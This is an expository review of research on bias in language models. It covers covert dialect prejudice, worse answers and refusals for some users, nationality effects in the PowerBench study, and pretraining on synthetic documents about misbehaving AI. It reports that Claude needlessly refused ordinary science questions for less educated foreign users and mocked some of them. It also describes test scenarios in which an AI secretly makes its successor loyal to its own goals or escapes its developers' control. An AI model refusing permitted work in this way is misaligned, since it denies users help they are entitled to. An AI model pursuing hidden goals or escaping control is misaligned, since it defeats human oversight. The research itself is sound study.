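Letters would make a better test, since these models' training text includes many of them and Talkie's chat version was trained on letter-writing manuals. A researcher could give the base version of Talkie a few sample letters of recommendation, then prompt it to write new ones for applicants who differ only in religion or nationality. Levine and colleagues have already built a suitable comparison model, a "modern twin" that has the same design and used the same amount of computation but was trained on web text. If Talkie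 wrote weaker letters for Jewish applicants and the twin didn't, the difference would have to come from their training text.

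## Prejudice against speakers of African American English

Unlike the historical models, models trained on modern text provide evidence of worse treatment. The clearest case concerns African American English, a dialect with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. In this dialect, "he be driving" means he drives regularly.

These tests don't mention race, so the model can only infer it from how a person writes. They therefore measure covert prejudice, which a model expresses when the prompt only implies a group, rather than overt prejudice, which it expresses when the prompt names the group. If Weeber and colleagues are right about socially desirable answers, the two can differ widely in tuned models.

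### Matched guise probing

Since 1960, researchers have studied attitudes to languages and dialects by playing people recordings of the same message in two accents and asking what each speaker is like. The content is the same, so any difference in the answers should reflect the listener's attitude to the speaker's group. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted this test to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* and called their version matched guise probing.

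They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into Standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The researchers put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says [text] tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to an adjective x as the next word. The association score for that adjective is

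q(x) = (1/n) × Σ ln [P(x | dialect text) / P(x | standard text)]

where n is the number of pairs and the sum runs over all of them. If "lazy" had a probability of 2% after the dialect text and 1% after the standard one, that pair would contribute ln 2, or about 0.69. A positive score means that the model links the adjective more strongly with the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues also compared unpaired tweets, which differ in topic as well as dialect, and the results were broadly the same.

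### Adjectives, jobs and verdicts

The study tested 12 versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The adjectives came from a series of studies that began in 1933, in which American students picked the traits they thought typical of various ethnic groups. For GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the five adjectives most strongly linked to the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". All three words were also among the students' top five for Black Americans in 1933 and 1951.

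When the prompt named Black people instead, the models' associations were much more positive. In four of the five models, the overt stereotypes were more favourable than any the studies had recorded in people, while the covert ones were less favourable than any recorded in people.

Hofmann and colleagues then replaced the adjectives with occupations. The average score was −0.046, so a typical job was about 4.5% less probable after a dialect text. That difference is small, but it varied by type of job. Jobs that need a degree, such as professor and economist, had the weakest link to the dialect, while cook, soldier and guard were among those with the strongest.

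In the last experiments, the model acted as a court whose only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. It convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in the dialect and 62.1% of those who wrote in Standard American English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the model chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of the dialect writers and 22.8% of the others. The rates mean little, because the model had to choose between two words and the tweets had nothing to do with a crime. The gaps between the groups matter more, since the content was the same in the paired texts. They show worse treatment of dialect writers, which is the third of the four levels, though only in a hypothetical decision. Real evidence about a crime might reduce the effect of dialect.

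Hofmann and colleagues found that a negative reaction to unusual English in general could not adequately explain the stereotypes, after testing models with Appalachian English and with deliberately garbled text. Single features of African American English, such as "finna" for "about to", were enough to trigger the stereotypes.

### What human feedback changed

Unlike its predecessor GPT-3, GPT-3.5 was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of responses. Hofmann and colleagues compared how favourable each model's top five adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

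| What the prompt contained | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The name of the racial group | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The overt associations improved greatly, which widened the gap between them and the covert ones from about 1.4 to 2.1 points. The small change in the covert associations could easily be chance. GPT-3.5 also had a newer base model, so human feedback wasn't the only difference.

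Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers know about overt racism and remove much of it through data filtering and human feedback. Common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*. They trained a small Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the same scores, and its bias fell on several traits when it rated tweets one at a time. The improvement didn't reliably carry over when it rated two tweets side by side.

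### Larger gaps in newer assistants

Newer assistants show the same tendency as the models in the 2024 study. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, on labelling short texts, a job that researchers and companies increasingly give to language models. One experiment changed only the first name in a short self-introduction, and the other changed only the dialect. The table gives the average change in the share of "yes" answers, in percentage points.

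| Is this true of the person? | Black name instead of white name | Dialect instead of standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Hireable | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Self-disciplined | −6.0 | −14.8 |
| Educated speaker | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Professional tone | −0.9 | −77.4 |

All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable but people who wrote in African American English as less hireable. Törnberg suggests that instruction tuning has overcorrected for names because auditors usually check names. When people wrote in the dialect, the share that Llama 4 Maverick judged likely to have been in prison rose from 0% to 22%.

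The two largest gaps are the hardest to interpret. Törnberg's dialect texts use "ain't" and "-in'" endings, which many English speakers treat as informal, so a model that rates them as unprofessional may be reflecting that convention. The hireability gap is better evidence of prejudice, but it may also partly reflect informality, because the experiment had no casual Standard American English version for comparison. It also used only 15 pairs of self-introductions.

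The layout of the test may also have widened the gaps. Each prompt contained ten texts drawn at random from both dialects, so it usually included both. Kondapally and colleagues had three models rate the 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, and the gaps were larger when both versions of a tweet appeared in the same prompt. Putting several texts in one prompt is realistic, because an employer who uses a model to rank applicants would also give it several at once.

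Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect in the prompt made the bias worse. Hofmann and colleagues named the race instead, which may explain why their 2024 result seems to contradict this finding. Safety training may have taught models to be careful with the word "Black" but not with the name of a dialect.

### Small effects in ten open models

*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) found much smaller gaps in next-word probabilities. The study tested ten open models from Western, Middle Eastern and East Asian developers. It used a sample of 260 tweets in African American English, their standard translations, and versions generated by a language model in Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English, the variety used in formal settings. It measured the probability each model assigned to various adjectives describing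 the speaker as a tenant, neighbour or roommate.

Negative adjectives were on average about 17% more probable after African American English than after Standard American English, a standardised effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.18. If the scores followed a bell curve, a negative adjective would be more probable after African American English in about 57% of cases, compared with 50% if dialect made no difference. The effect for Nigerian Pidgin was smaller still (d = 0.12), and negative adjectives were less probable after Nigerian Standard English than after Standard American English.

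Abdullah and Orji also replaced the dialect sentence with a trivial fact, such as whether the person likes red or blue. Dialect moved the scores only 1.03 to 1.51 times as much as changing this fact did. Abdullah and Orji therefore rely on the direction of the effect, which is more convincing than its size. All ten models linked African American English with more negative adjectives for a roommate, and nine of them did so for a neighbour.

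Some of the effect may come from unfamiliarity. The dialect sentences were much harder for the models to predict, and after them, both "dirty" and "clean" became more probable descriptions of a roommate. When the next word is hard to predict, a model may spread its probability over more words, good and bad. This can't be the whole explanation, because positive adjectives became less probable overall. Abdullah and Orji report a correlation of 0.92 between how hard a variety was to predict and how negatively the models judged it. But it rests on four varieties, one of which scores zero by definition, and chance alone would produce a correlation this strong about 8% of the time.

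### A Dutch comparison

Similar associations exist in Dutch. Straattaal ("street language") mixes Dutch with words from languages such as Sranan and Moroccan Arabic, for example *doekoe* for money. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) had seven models assign each word in a list of Straattaal and standard words to one of two names, such as Mohamed and Thomas. A score of 1 means that every Straattaal word went to the name associated with migrants and every standard word to the other, and 0 means no pattern.

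The scores ranged from 0.05 for Qwen3-30B to 0.87 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Forty Dutch speakers who did a shorter version scored 0.84. These scores measure association, the first level, and much of that association is probably just knowledge, since Straattaal developed among migrant communities.

In a separate task, another group of 83 people rated Straattaal 44 points below standard Dutch on a 100-point scale from negative to positive. When the prompt didn't tell the models whose view to take, they were less negative than people, with a gap of roughly 25 points based on the published averages.

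### Whether a shared prejudice must come from web text

Because their ten models agree, Abdullah and Orji conclude that the bias comes from pretraining on web text. The models' developers are in different countries, so the cause is unlikely to be specific to one company. But the models have more in common than web text, and another shared feature could explain the bias.

Many developers use the same public datasets for post-training, and some of these contain the output of other models. SlimOrca, for example, is an instruction dataset built with GPT-4. If GPT-4 is prejudiced against a dialect, models trained on its answers could pick up the prejudice, wherever their developers are based. The distilled Llama may have picked up DeepSeek-R1's habits in the same way.

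The reward models used in post-training are another possible source. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 of them in *Rejected Dialects*. All 17 gave higher scores to standard English than to a machine translation of the same text into African American English. On text written by people, however, only six gave clearly higher scores to the standard version, and nine gave higher scores to the dialect. Clumsy translation may therefore partly explain the first result.

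Hofmann, Kondapally, and Abdullah and Orji also all took their American sentences from the same collection of tweets and translations, so a quirk in the translations could affect the results for every model in all three studies. Törnberg wrote new texts and still found the bias, so such a quirk is less likely to explain the whole effect.

The best evidence that pretraining can cause prejudice against the dialect comes from the older study, which found it in GPT-2 and RoBERTa. These models had no instruction tuning or human feedback, and they came out before developers began training models on other chatbots' answers. Pretraining text is therefore enough to produce this prejudice, even if it isn't the only source in current assistants.

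It is less clear which text is responsible. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 public pretraining corpora and found very little African American English, as little as 0.007% of the documents in one. Most of the automatic filters they tested were more likely to keep standard English. Three annotators who speak the dialect judged that over a quarter of the examples in one corpus might be unsuitable for a model to imitate, though they rarely agreed on which ones. The text included rap lyrics and posts from companies' social media accounts. Hofmann and colleagues also mention parodies of Black speech. A model could learn contempt for the dialect from such parodies without reading any statement about its speakers. Nobody has yet tested this by changing the corpus.

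*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) combines the findings on corpora and reward models to describe bias throughout the training process. That description may be right, but neither study traced the bias from its source into a finished model.

### Base models and their tuned versions

Testing a base model and its tuned version on the same prompts would help separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. Any bias in the base model was there before post-training, which must account for any change in the tuned version. None of the 2026 dialect studies reports this comparison. Törnberg tested only finished assistants. Abdullah and Orji included both base and tuned models among their ten but left the comparison for later work.

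*Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, 2025) applied matched guise probing to two small models before and after training on human preference data meant to make them more helpful and less harmful. It tested three kinds of this training on Llama 3 8B and one on Mistral 7B. The covert associations were present before training and hardly changed, while the overt ones changed more.

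However, the two base models, Llama 3 and Mistral, had clearly different prejudices. Llama 3 linked both very bad and very good traits with the dialect, and neutral ones with standard English. This difference is evidence against the idea that web text gives every model the same bias.

Barnhart and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, so more extensive training might have a larger effect. Meta's own tuned version of Llama 3 showed weaker stereotypes in the paired texts, but it linked most traits, good and bad, with standard English. Covert prejudice can therefore survive safety training, but a large developer's post-training may also change its form.

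*Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) tested two smaller Llama models over the course of such training, using different tests. Overt bias fell towards zero, but bias on indirect tests stayed about the same.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found that the tuned version of Llama 3 70B linked "black" with negative words more often than the base version did. In a task pairing "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", the base model gave the negative word to "black" 64.1% of the time and the tuned model 91.4%. When asked directly whether they agreed with such pairings, the base model agreed in 49.6% of cases and the tuned model in 8.1%.

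The increase may have less to do with race than it seems. Revolvers are often black, and the tuned model behaved almost the same when the prompt made clear that the words were colours (93.6%). With names such as DeShawn and Jake, the figure fell to 38.5%, below the 50% expected from chance.

### No sign of an aim to harm

These models judge speakers of African American English more harshly, although nobody trained them to do so. Hofmann and colleagues describe the prejudice as persisting "on a deeper level" beneath the models' polite statements about race, but the experiments don't show that the models are concealing an opinion. Oldenhof and colleagues warn that an indirect test can reveal an association without revealing an attitude. In their word-sorting task, many of the human participants seemed to notice the two categories and sort the words deliberately.

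To harm a speaker knowingly, a model would have to represent that it was treating the speaker unfairly against the user's wishes, and none of these studies looked for that. The closest evidence points against knowing harm. Sun and colleagues examined the internal activity of the smaller Llama 3 8B and found that the tuned version mostly represented "black" and "white" as colours in the ambiguous prompts. When they inserted activity from a prompt that was plainly about race, the share of biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. If dialect works the same way, a tuned model may judge these speakers harshly partly because it doesn't recognise that race is involved.

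## Worse answers and more refusals for some users

The dialect studies asked models to judge people, which doesn't show whether those people also get worse help. Differential effort means doing the same task less well, less completely or less willingly when it is for a particular group. Researchers usually test for it by keeping the request the same and changing only the description of the person making it.

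### Biographies before exam questions

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short first-person biography of the user before multiple-choice questions. They used 1,000 science questions from the SciQ dataset and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. One biography described a Harvard-educated neuroscientist from Boston. Others described Jimmy, who had little schooling and fixed old cars in small-town Texas, or Alexei, a Russian villager who wrote in broken English. The models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, which newer models have long since replaced.

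On TruthfulQA, all three models scored lower for users with less education or non-native English than with no user biography. To isolate the effect of education, Poole-Dayan and colleagues also wrote two pairs of biographies, one American and one Iranian, in which only the user's level of education differed within each pair. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on SciQ.

| Biography | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B | Claude 3 Opus |
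|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 88.7 | 95.6 |
| American, more educated | 95.4 | 67.4 | 94.1 |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0 | 77.0 | 94.8 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 74.3 | 91.7 |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 66.0 | 69.3 |

GPT-4's score barely changed. Llama's score fell with every user biography, and it fell almost as much for the educated American as for the less educated Iranian, so prejudice against Iranians or less educated people can't explain most of the drop. Claude's score fell sharply with only one biography.

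Claude's 69.3% doesn't isolate the effect of nationality. Claude did as well for the educated Iranian as for the educated American. The researchers matched the biographies within each country but not between countries, so the 22-point gap between the less educated users may partly reflect other differences in the text. A separate test used biographies adapted from the web pages of real doctoral students. Compared with no biography, Claude's SciQ score was a few points lower for the Iranian students (92.9% for a man and 91.3% for a woman) but no lower for the Chinese students, and its TruthfulQA score was higher for the Chinese students. A model that had learned to treat America's rivals as enemies would presumably do worse for both groups.

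Claude also refused to answer 10.9% of questions from foreign users with little education, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography, 3.0% for less educated Americans and 3.8% for educated foreigners. GPT-4 and Llama refused less than 2% of the time for every type of user. Refusals counted against the score, so they may account for much of Claude's drop. For less educated users from Iran or Russia, Claude avoided topics including nuclear power, reproductive anatomy, drugs and Judaism. On a SciQ question about which type of bomb releases more of its energy as heat, Claude correctly answered a nuclear bomb when there was no biography. It told the less educated Russian user that it wasn't comfortable discussing explosives and suggested talking about fishing or folk music.

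Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals by hand and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's responses to less educated users, against less than 1% for highly educated ones. In some of these replies, Claude was writing as the user instead of to the user. Asked a biology question after Jimmy's biography, it claimed not to know and wrote, "This ol' boy's expertise lies more in automotive repair and wood whittlin'", which are Jimmy's own hobbies. The prompt made this mistake easy because it was a first-person biography followed directly by a question. A model that answers as a man with little schooling will get science questions wrong because it predicts that he would. That relies on a stereotype about what such people know, but it isn't an attempt to give Jimmy worse service. This doesn't explain every case, because other replies in broken English addressed Alexei by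 name.

The study shows worse treatment of some users, at least by Claude, but it doesn't isolate which stage of training caused it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect both biased training text and human raters, who may reward answers that confirm their mistaken beliefs, but tested neither explanation.

### Politics and football teams

Refusals can also depend on a user's politics. For *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5, another old model. Each conversation began with a user's introduction, which ChatGPT had written, followed by a request that the model refused only some of the time.

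| Request | Refused for conservative users | Refused for liberal users |
|---|---|---|
| Argue for a conservative position | 44% | 76% |
| Argue for a liberal position | 68% | 40% |

The gaps are large but nearly symmetrical. GPT-3.5 tended to withhold arguments that the user would probably dislike, and was not hostile to conservatives or to liberals. Li and colleagues describe this as sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's views. Users' politics made no significant difference when they asked for censored information, such as how to do something illegal.

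GPT-3.5 also treated users as more or less conservative based on other facts about them. Li and colleagues measured this by correlating the pattern of requests it refused for each user with the pattern for conservatives, then subtracting the correlation with the pattern for liberals. By this measure, the model treated older users as more conservative than younger ones and men as more conservative than women. It treated a Cuban American as more conservative than the other Hispanic users, which matches American polling. The measure also varied with the football team a user supported, and it correlated at 0.42 with how conservative the team's real fans are.

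The result in the paper's title is weaker. GPT-3.5 refused fans of the Los Angeles Chargers 5% to 10% more than fans of the Philadelphia Eagles, depending on the type of request. But one of the league's 32 teams had to have the highest refusal rate, and each team had only five introductions, all written by ChatGPT in a single message. When Li and colleagues compared two sets of introductions for the same ethnic group, refusals of requests for censored information differed significantly between the sets. The same caution applies to their finding that GPT-3.5 refused these requests more often when they came from women and Asian Americans.

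### Stating an identity or sounding like it

Most users don't state their identity when they prompt a model. *Dialect vs Demographics* compared prompts in which the user stated an identity with prompts that only implied one through dialect. Two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, completed 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts began with a statement such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Others gave the instruction in African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The control prompts gave it in Standard American English with no stated identity.

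Qwen never refused. Compared with stating that the user was white, stating that the user was Black raised the probability that Gemma would refuse by 7.5 percentage points, while stating that the user was Singaporean lowered it by 1.8 points. But nearly 98% of the 1,743 responses counted as refusals were "soft". Many of these were requests for the full prompt, which is a reasonable reply to half a sentence. Only 38 were refusals on policy grounds, and the white user received more of these than any other user.

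The study's counts suggest that refusals almost disappeared in the dialect prompts mostly because those prompts left out the user's biography. The study instead concludes that dialect works as a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safety training. Out of roughly 2,200 responses in each condition, Gemma gave 630 soft refusals to the user who said he was Black, and 848 to the white and Singaporean users combined. It gave 116 when the instruction was in African American English, slightly more than the 95 in the control condition, which used plain Standard English and no biography. Only Singlish, with 16 soft refusals, had clearly fewer than the control.

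The experiment also had no condition that gave the user's job but not his race. Even the white and Singaporean users received soft refusals about 19% of the time on average, compared with 4% in the control, so much of the effect seems to come from the opening statement rather than race. Even so, Gemma treated Black users worse than white users. This gap also differs from the results on judgements about people, where naming a race usually produced milder output than dialect did.

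### Code for 18 kinds of developer

The coding study by Gupta and colleagues uses a task closer to ordinary work. Its puzzles aren't about people, and hidden tests check whether a program is correct, so a grader's prejudice can't affect the result. The developers in the prompts were Brazilian, Indian or Spanish and had either one or seven years of experience.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's correctness fell slightly on average, and by 3.6% for the worst-affected user description, while GPT-OSS-120B's rose by between 3.4% and 5.7% for all 18 descriptions. If web text had taught models to give worse answers to Indians or women, correctness should not move in opposite directions in two models trained on much of the same text.

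The loss in correctness was small, even though the test was more likely to find an effect than ordinary use would be. Before the main experiment, Gupta and colleagues tried five ways of including the description and chose the one that most reliably made the model mention the developer's background. In the main experiment, as many as 65% of responses contained some trace of that background, such as a greeting of "Namaste" to an Indian developer.

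The researchers also had to leave out 3,928 of GPT-OSS-120B's answers, about a fifth of the total, because the model didn't finish them. Most were for hard problems. They left out 275 answers for the neutral prompt and between 177 and 228 for each description. This probably left the neutral prompt with a slightly easier set of problems, in which case the true gain from adding a description would be larger than the published one.

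### Taking power across borders

None of these studies tests hostility toward a country well, because they describe only the user. A hostile model might refuse to help someone from a country it disfavours, but it might also readily help others act against that country. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) varied both the user's country and the country being acted against. It tested 24 models, 12 from American developers and 12 from Chinese ones, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

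The benchmark has 576 requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's. Each request has a user and a target (the person or group the request concerns) and belongs to one of three types.

- In self-empowerment, the user gains power and nobody loses any.
- In disempowerment, the target loses power and the user gains none.
- In power grabbing, the user takes power from the target. For example, a new graduate wants help to become the sole official in charge of a national archive's terms, which its contributors currently decide by vote.

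Another 192 control requests would not shift power but are awkward in other ways, such as asking how a type of scam works. None of the power requests mentions an illegal method.

Martorell and colleagues put the user's country in the system prompt and the target's nationality in the request, as in "a Nigerian logistics supervisor". They then swapped the two. The countries were the United States, China, and three groups of 21 countries close to the United States, close to China, or neutral. A language model was used to classify whether each response gave any significant help, and its verdicts matched those of the majority of human annotators on 88% of a sample of 60.

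When one country was the United States or one of its allies and the other was China or one of its allies, swapping the two changed the average refusal rate by at most 1.7 percentage points for any type of request. When both countries were neutral, the rate changed by at most 0.5 points. Users of these models would hardly notice such differences.

The gap is small because each swap changes both the user's country and the target's country, and these changes have larger effects that partly cancel out. Martorell and colleagues separated them with a statistical model that covered all the pairings. The table shows how much the odds of a refusal rose when one party was Chinese instead of American.

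| Type of request | Chinese user instead of American | Chinese target instead of American |
|---|---|---|
| Self-empowerment | 1.47 | 1.26 |
| Disempowerment | 1.53 | 1.78 |
| Power grabbing | 1.36 | 1.46 |
| Control | 1.37 | 1.37 |

Suppose an American asks for a Chinese target to lose power, and the two then swap places. The user is now Chinese, which multiplies the odds of a refusal by 1.53. The target is now American, which divides them by 1.78. The result is

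1.53 / 1.78 ≈ 0.86

so the odds fall by only 14%. In the control requests, the two effects cancel exactly. These odds ratios compare responses to the same request by the same model. Many requests are almost never refused by any model, so the overall refusal rate changes less than the ratios suggest, probably by a few percentage points.

The models refused Chinese users more than American ones in every type of request, including those that shifted no power. They were also less likely to refuse requests against American targets than against targets from any other group. Their odds of refusing to help reduce an American target's power were 30% below the average for the five groups of countries, and their odds of refusing to help with power grabbing were 23% below it.

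When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds of a refusal roughly doubled for all three types of power request, a larger effect than nationality had. For power grabbing, the refusal rate rose from 21.8% to 29.7%.

### What this means for national enmity

Chinese and American models did not each side with their developer's country, as would be expected if Chinese models had learned hostility toward America from Chinese text and American models had learned the reverse. American models' odds of refusing were 22% lower when an American or allied target stood to lose power, with no particular beneficiary, than when the target was on China's side. For Chinese models, the odds were 13% lower. The two figures don't differ significantly, but with only 12 models from each country, the test could miss a moderate difference.

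The effects of the user's and the target's country also don't fit hostility. A model hostile to China should refuse Chinese users more often and refuse requests aimed at Chinese targets less often. These models refused more in both cases. Any mention of China seems to make them cautious, which would make sense if they treat it as a sensitive subject. Similarly, refusal rates rose for every type of request when the prompt named any nationalities. For disempowerment requests, the rate rose from 14.5% to 23.1%, though the added line in the system prompt could also have contributed.

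A reluctance to help the powerful might explain why American targets got the least protection, but not why American users were refused less often than Chinese users. The countries with close ties to China, which include Iran, North Korea and Syria, are generally poorer, less democratic and more often under sanctions than the American allies, so some of the caution about them may have little to do with China.

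Other researchers have found similar patterns. Martorell and colleagues' review of earlier work reports that Khorramrouz and Levy (2026) sent three American models harmful requests aimed at 21 nationalities, and all three refused least often when the targets were Americans. That result is hard to explain as simple national loyalty. Kim and colleagues (2026) found that models refused an American who wanted a joke mocking Chinese people more often than a Chinese person who wanted a joke mocking Americans.

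The results do not rule out pretraining as a source of bias about countries. Developers in both countries train on large amounts of English web text, which could give all the models the same bias. All the requests that named nationalities were in English. Waight and colleagues found that American models gave answers more favourable to China when asked in Chinese, so the language of a conversation may matter more than where the developer is based. Martorell and colleagues translated their requests into Chinese and six other languages, but only the versions that did not name nationalities. Nobody has yet tested the requests with swapped nationalities in Chinese.

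### Explanations that need no hostility

A model may adjust its answer to what it assumes the user can follow. In the code study, the losses were larger for junior developers than for senior ones, and Claude told one villager that a question seemed "outside the scope" of his life experiences. Simpler wording helps beginners, but a multiple-choice question has the same correct answer for everyone, and a beginner's program should still pass its tests. Tailoring can explain such errors, but it doesn't make them harmless. It better justifies shorter or plainer explanations, which none of these tests counted as failures.

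Safety training can also make a model refuse or become cautious because of a particular word. Claude's refusal to discuss nuclear power with a less educated Iranian and the caution about China in PowerBench seem to be examples. The user still gets worse treatment, and people from the countries concerned have good reason to object. But associating "Iran" and "nuclear" with danger is different from tending to work against Iranians, and it should not affect how a model handles a request about bar charts.

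The most mundane explanation is that any added text can disturb a model. Llama's drop on SciQ for an educated American is a clear example, and the code results also fit this explanation, since GPT-OSS-120B improved with every description it received. However, an added introduction doesn't always change the number of refusals. Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 refused no more often without an introduction, although its refusals were blunter. Comparing a biography with no biography can't separate the effect of a trait from the effect of added text, so a study needs a control biography of the same length and style that leaves out the trait. Comparing one group with another, as the PowerBench swaps do, also solves most of the problem.

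### Why a refusal gap says little about pretraining

Models learn to refuse requests mainly in post-training rather than pretraining, from examples and ratings that reflect the developer's policy. Some companies also put a separate filter in front of the model. Li and colleagues could only send prompts to GPT-3.5 and read its responses, so they couldn't tell which part of the system had produced a refusal.

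Pretraining can still influence who gets refused, because a model that has learned to refuse dangerous-looking requests relies partly on its associations to judge what looks dangerous. But the size of a refusal gap also depends on how cautious the developer made the model. Suppose a model refuses whenever its estimate of a request's harmfulness passes a threshold, that these estimates follow a bell curve, and that mentioning a group raises the estimate by 0.2 standard deviations. With the threshold one standard deviation above the average, mentioning the group raises the refusal rate from 15.9% to 21.2%, a gap of 5.3 points. With the threshold two standard deviations above the average, the rate rises from 2.3% to 3.6%, a gap of 1.3 points. The same association therefore produces a gap about four times as large in the more cautious model, which has the lower threshold.

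Real models differ even more in their caution. In PowerBench, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite refused 1% of the English requests about power and Grok 4.3 refused 35%. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 12% of these requests in English and 28% in French, while Grok refused 35% in English and 19% in Chinese. Across the panel, the languages in which one model refused most were almost unrelated to those in which another refused most. If refusals mainly reflected the web text that developers share, these patterns should be much more similar across models. Martorell and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bladon and Bent (2026) in which post-training moved a small open model toward its developer's side in disputes between two countries.

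It isn't always clear whether fewer refusals are better for a user, who may get more useful answers or more harmful ones. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, prompts written in dialect received fewer refusals than prompts that stated an identity, but they also received slightly more negative text about sensitive subjects, by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Wrong answers would be better evidence than refusals, because no developer deliberately trains a model to answer science questions wrongly for Russian villagers. A researcher could give the same biographies and questions to the base and tuned versions of Llama 3. If the base model answered less accurately with Alexei's biography than with an equally long biography of someone else, pretraining would be enough to produce the gap. The prompt would have to make clear that a teacher or expert was answering, because the base model might otherwise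 predict Alexei's own answer.

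## Pretraining on texts about misbehaving AI

The surest way to find out what a model learns from its pretraining text is to change the text and pretrain again. Because this is expensive, the experiments with Chinese state news and partisan tweets added text to a finished model instead. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) changed the pretraining corpus itself. It studied text about AI rather than about a group of people, and tested whether a model pretrained on text about misbehaving AI would misbehave.

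### Four versions of one corpus

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from about 550 billion tokens, mostly web text. The corpora differed only in what they contained about AI:

- **Unfiltered:** ordinary text, with whatever it happens to say about AI
- **Filtered:** the same text without documents that a word list flagged as being about AI or hostile machines
- **More misaligned AI:** ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI makes a harmful choice
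- **More aligned AI:** ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI makes the right choice

The filter flagged 9.3% of the main corpus and 7.9% of the text for the last stage of pretraining. It was crude, and the last-stage text it flagged included a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a course on networking.

To measure behaviour, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on writing about AI safety. Each question puts an AI in a situation with two options, one of them misaligned, meaning it goes against what the AI's developers or users want. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. For 2,671 of the questions, other language models wrote the synthetic documents, about 2,800 of each kind per question, in forms such as news articles, research papers and film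 plots. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect spreads beyond the situations in the training text.

### Misalignment before and after post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the share of misaligned choices when the prompt identified the model as an AI.

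| Corpus | Base model, questions with documents | Base model, textbook questions | Post-trained model, questions with documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 41% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| More misaligned AI | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| More aligned AI | 9% | 6% | 12% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, which extended to the textbook questions and persisted after post-training. Telling the model in the prompt to also be helpful, honest and harmless lowered the post-trained rates to 34% for the unfiltered corpus and 9% for the corpus with more documents about well-behaved AI.

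The documents about misbehaving AI had a much smaller effect. They raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% on the questions they were written for and not at all on the textbook questions. A model that guessed would choose the misaligned option half the time, so the rise could partly be a move towards guessing. After post-training, the model trained on these documents made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training.

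The result changed when the researchers added the misaligned documents only in a final billion tokens of continued pretraining, using about a tenth as much synthetic text. The base model then chose the misaligned option 74% of the time, more often than guessing can explain, and the rate was still about 48% after post-training. These results help show how much continued pretraining, which the experiments with state news and partisan tweets also used, can exaggerate an effect.

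The synthetic text slightly reduced general ability. After post-training, average scores on seven standard tests were 49% for the unfiltered model, 48% for the filtered one, 46% for the one trained on more text about misaligned AI and 45% for the one trained on more text about aligned AI. The last model's score on one test of easy science questions fell from 85% to 74%. Lower ability can't explain its misalignment rate of 9%, because a less capable model should move towards 50%. But only one model was trained on each corpus, so we don't know how much these figures would vary by chance.

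### How text about AI becomes behaviour

Tice and colleagues propose that a model learns from its corpus what "an AI" tends to do, then applies this to itself when a prompt describes it as an AI. This is close to ordinary text prediction. If thousands of documents describe an AI that could escape its developers' control and chooses not to, the most likely continuation of a prompt about an AI in that position is that the AI stays. Post-training then has to attach the assistant to one of the characters the model learned in pretraining, which *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* calls "persona binding".

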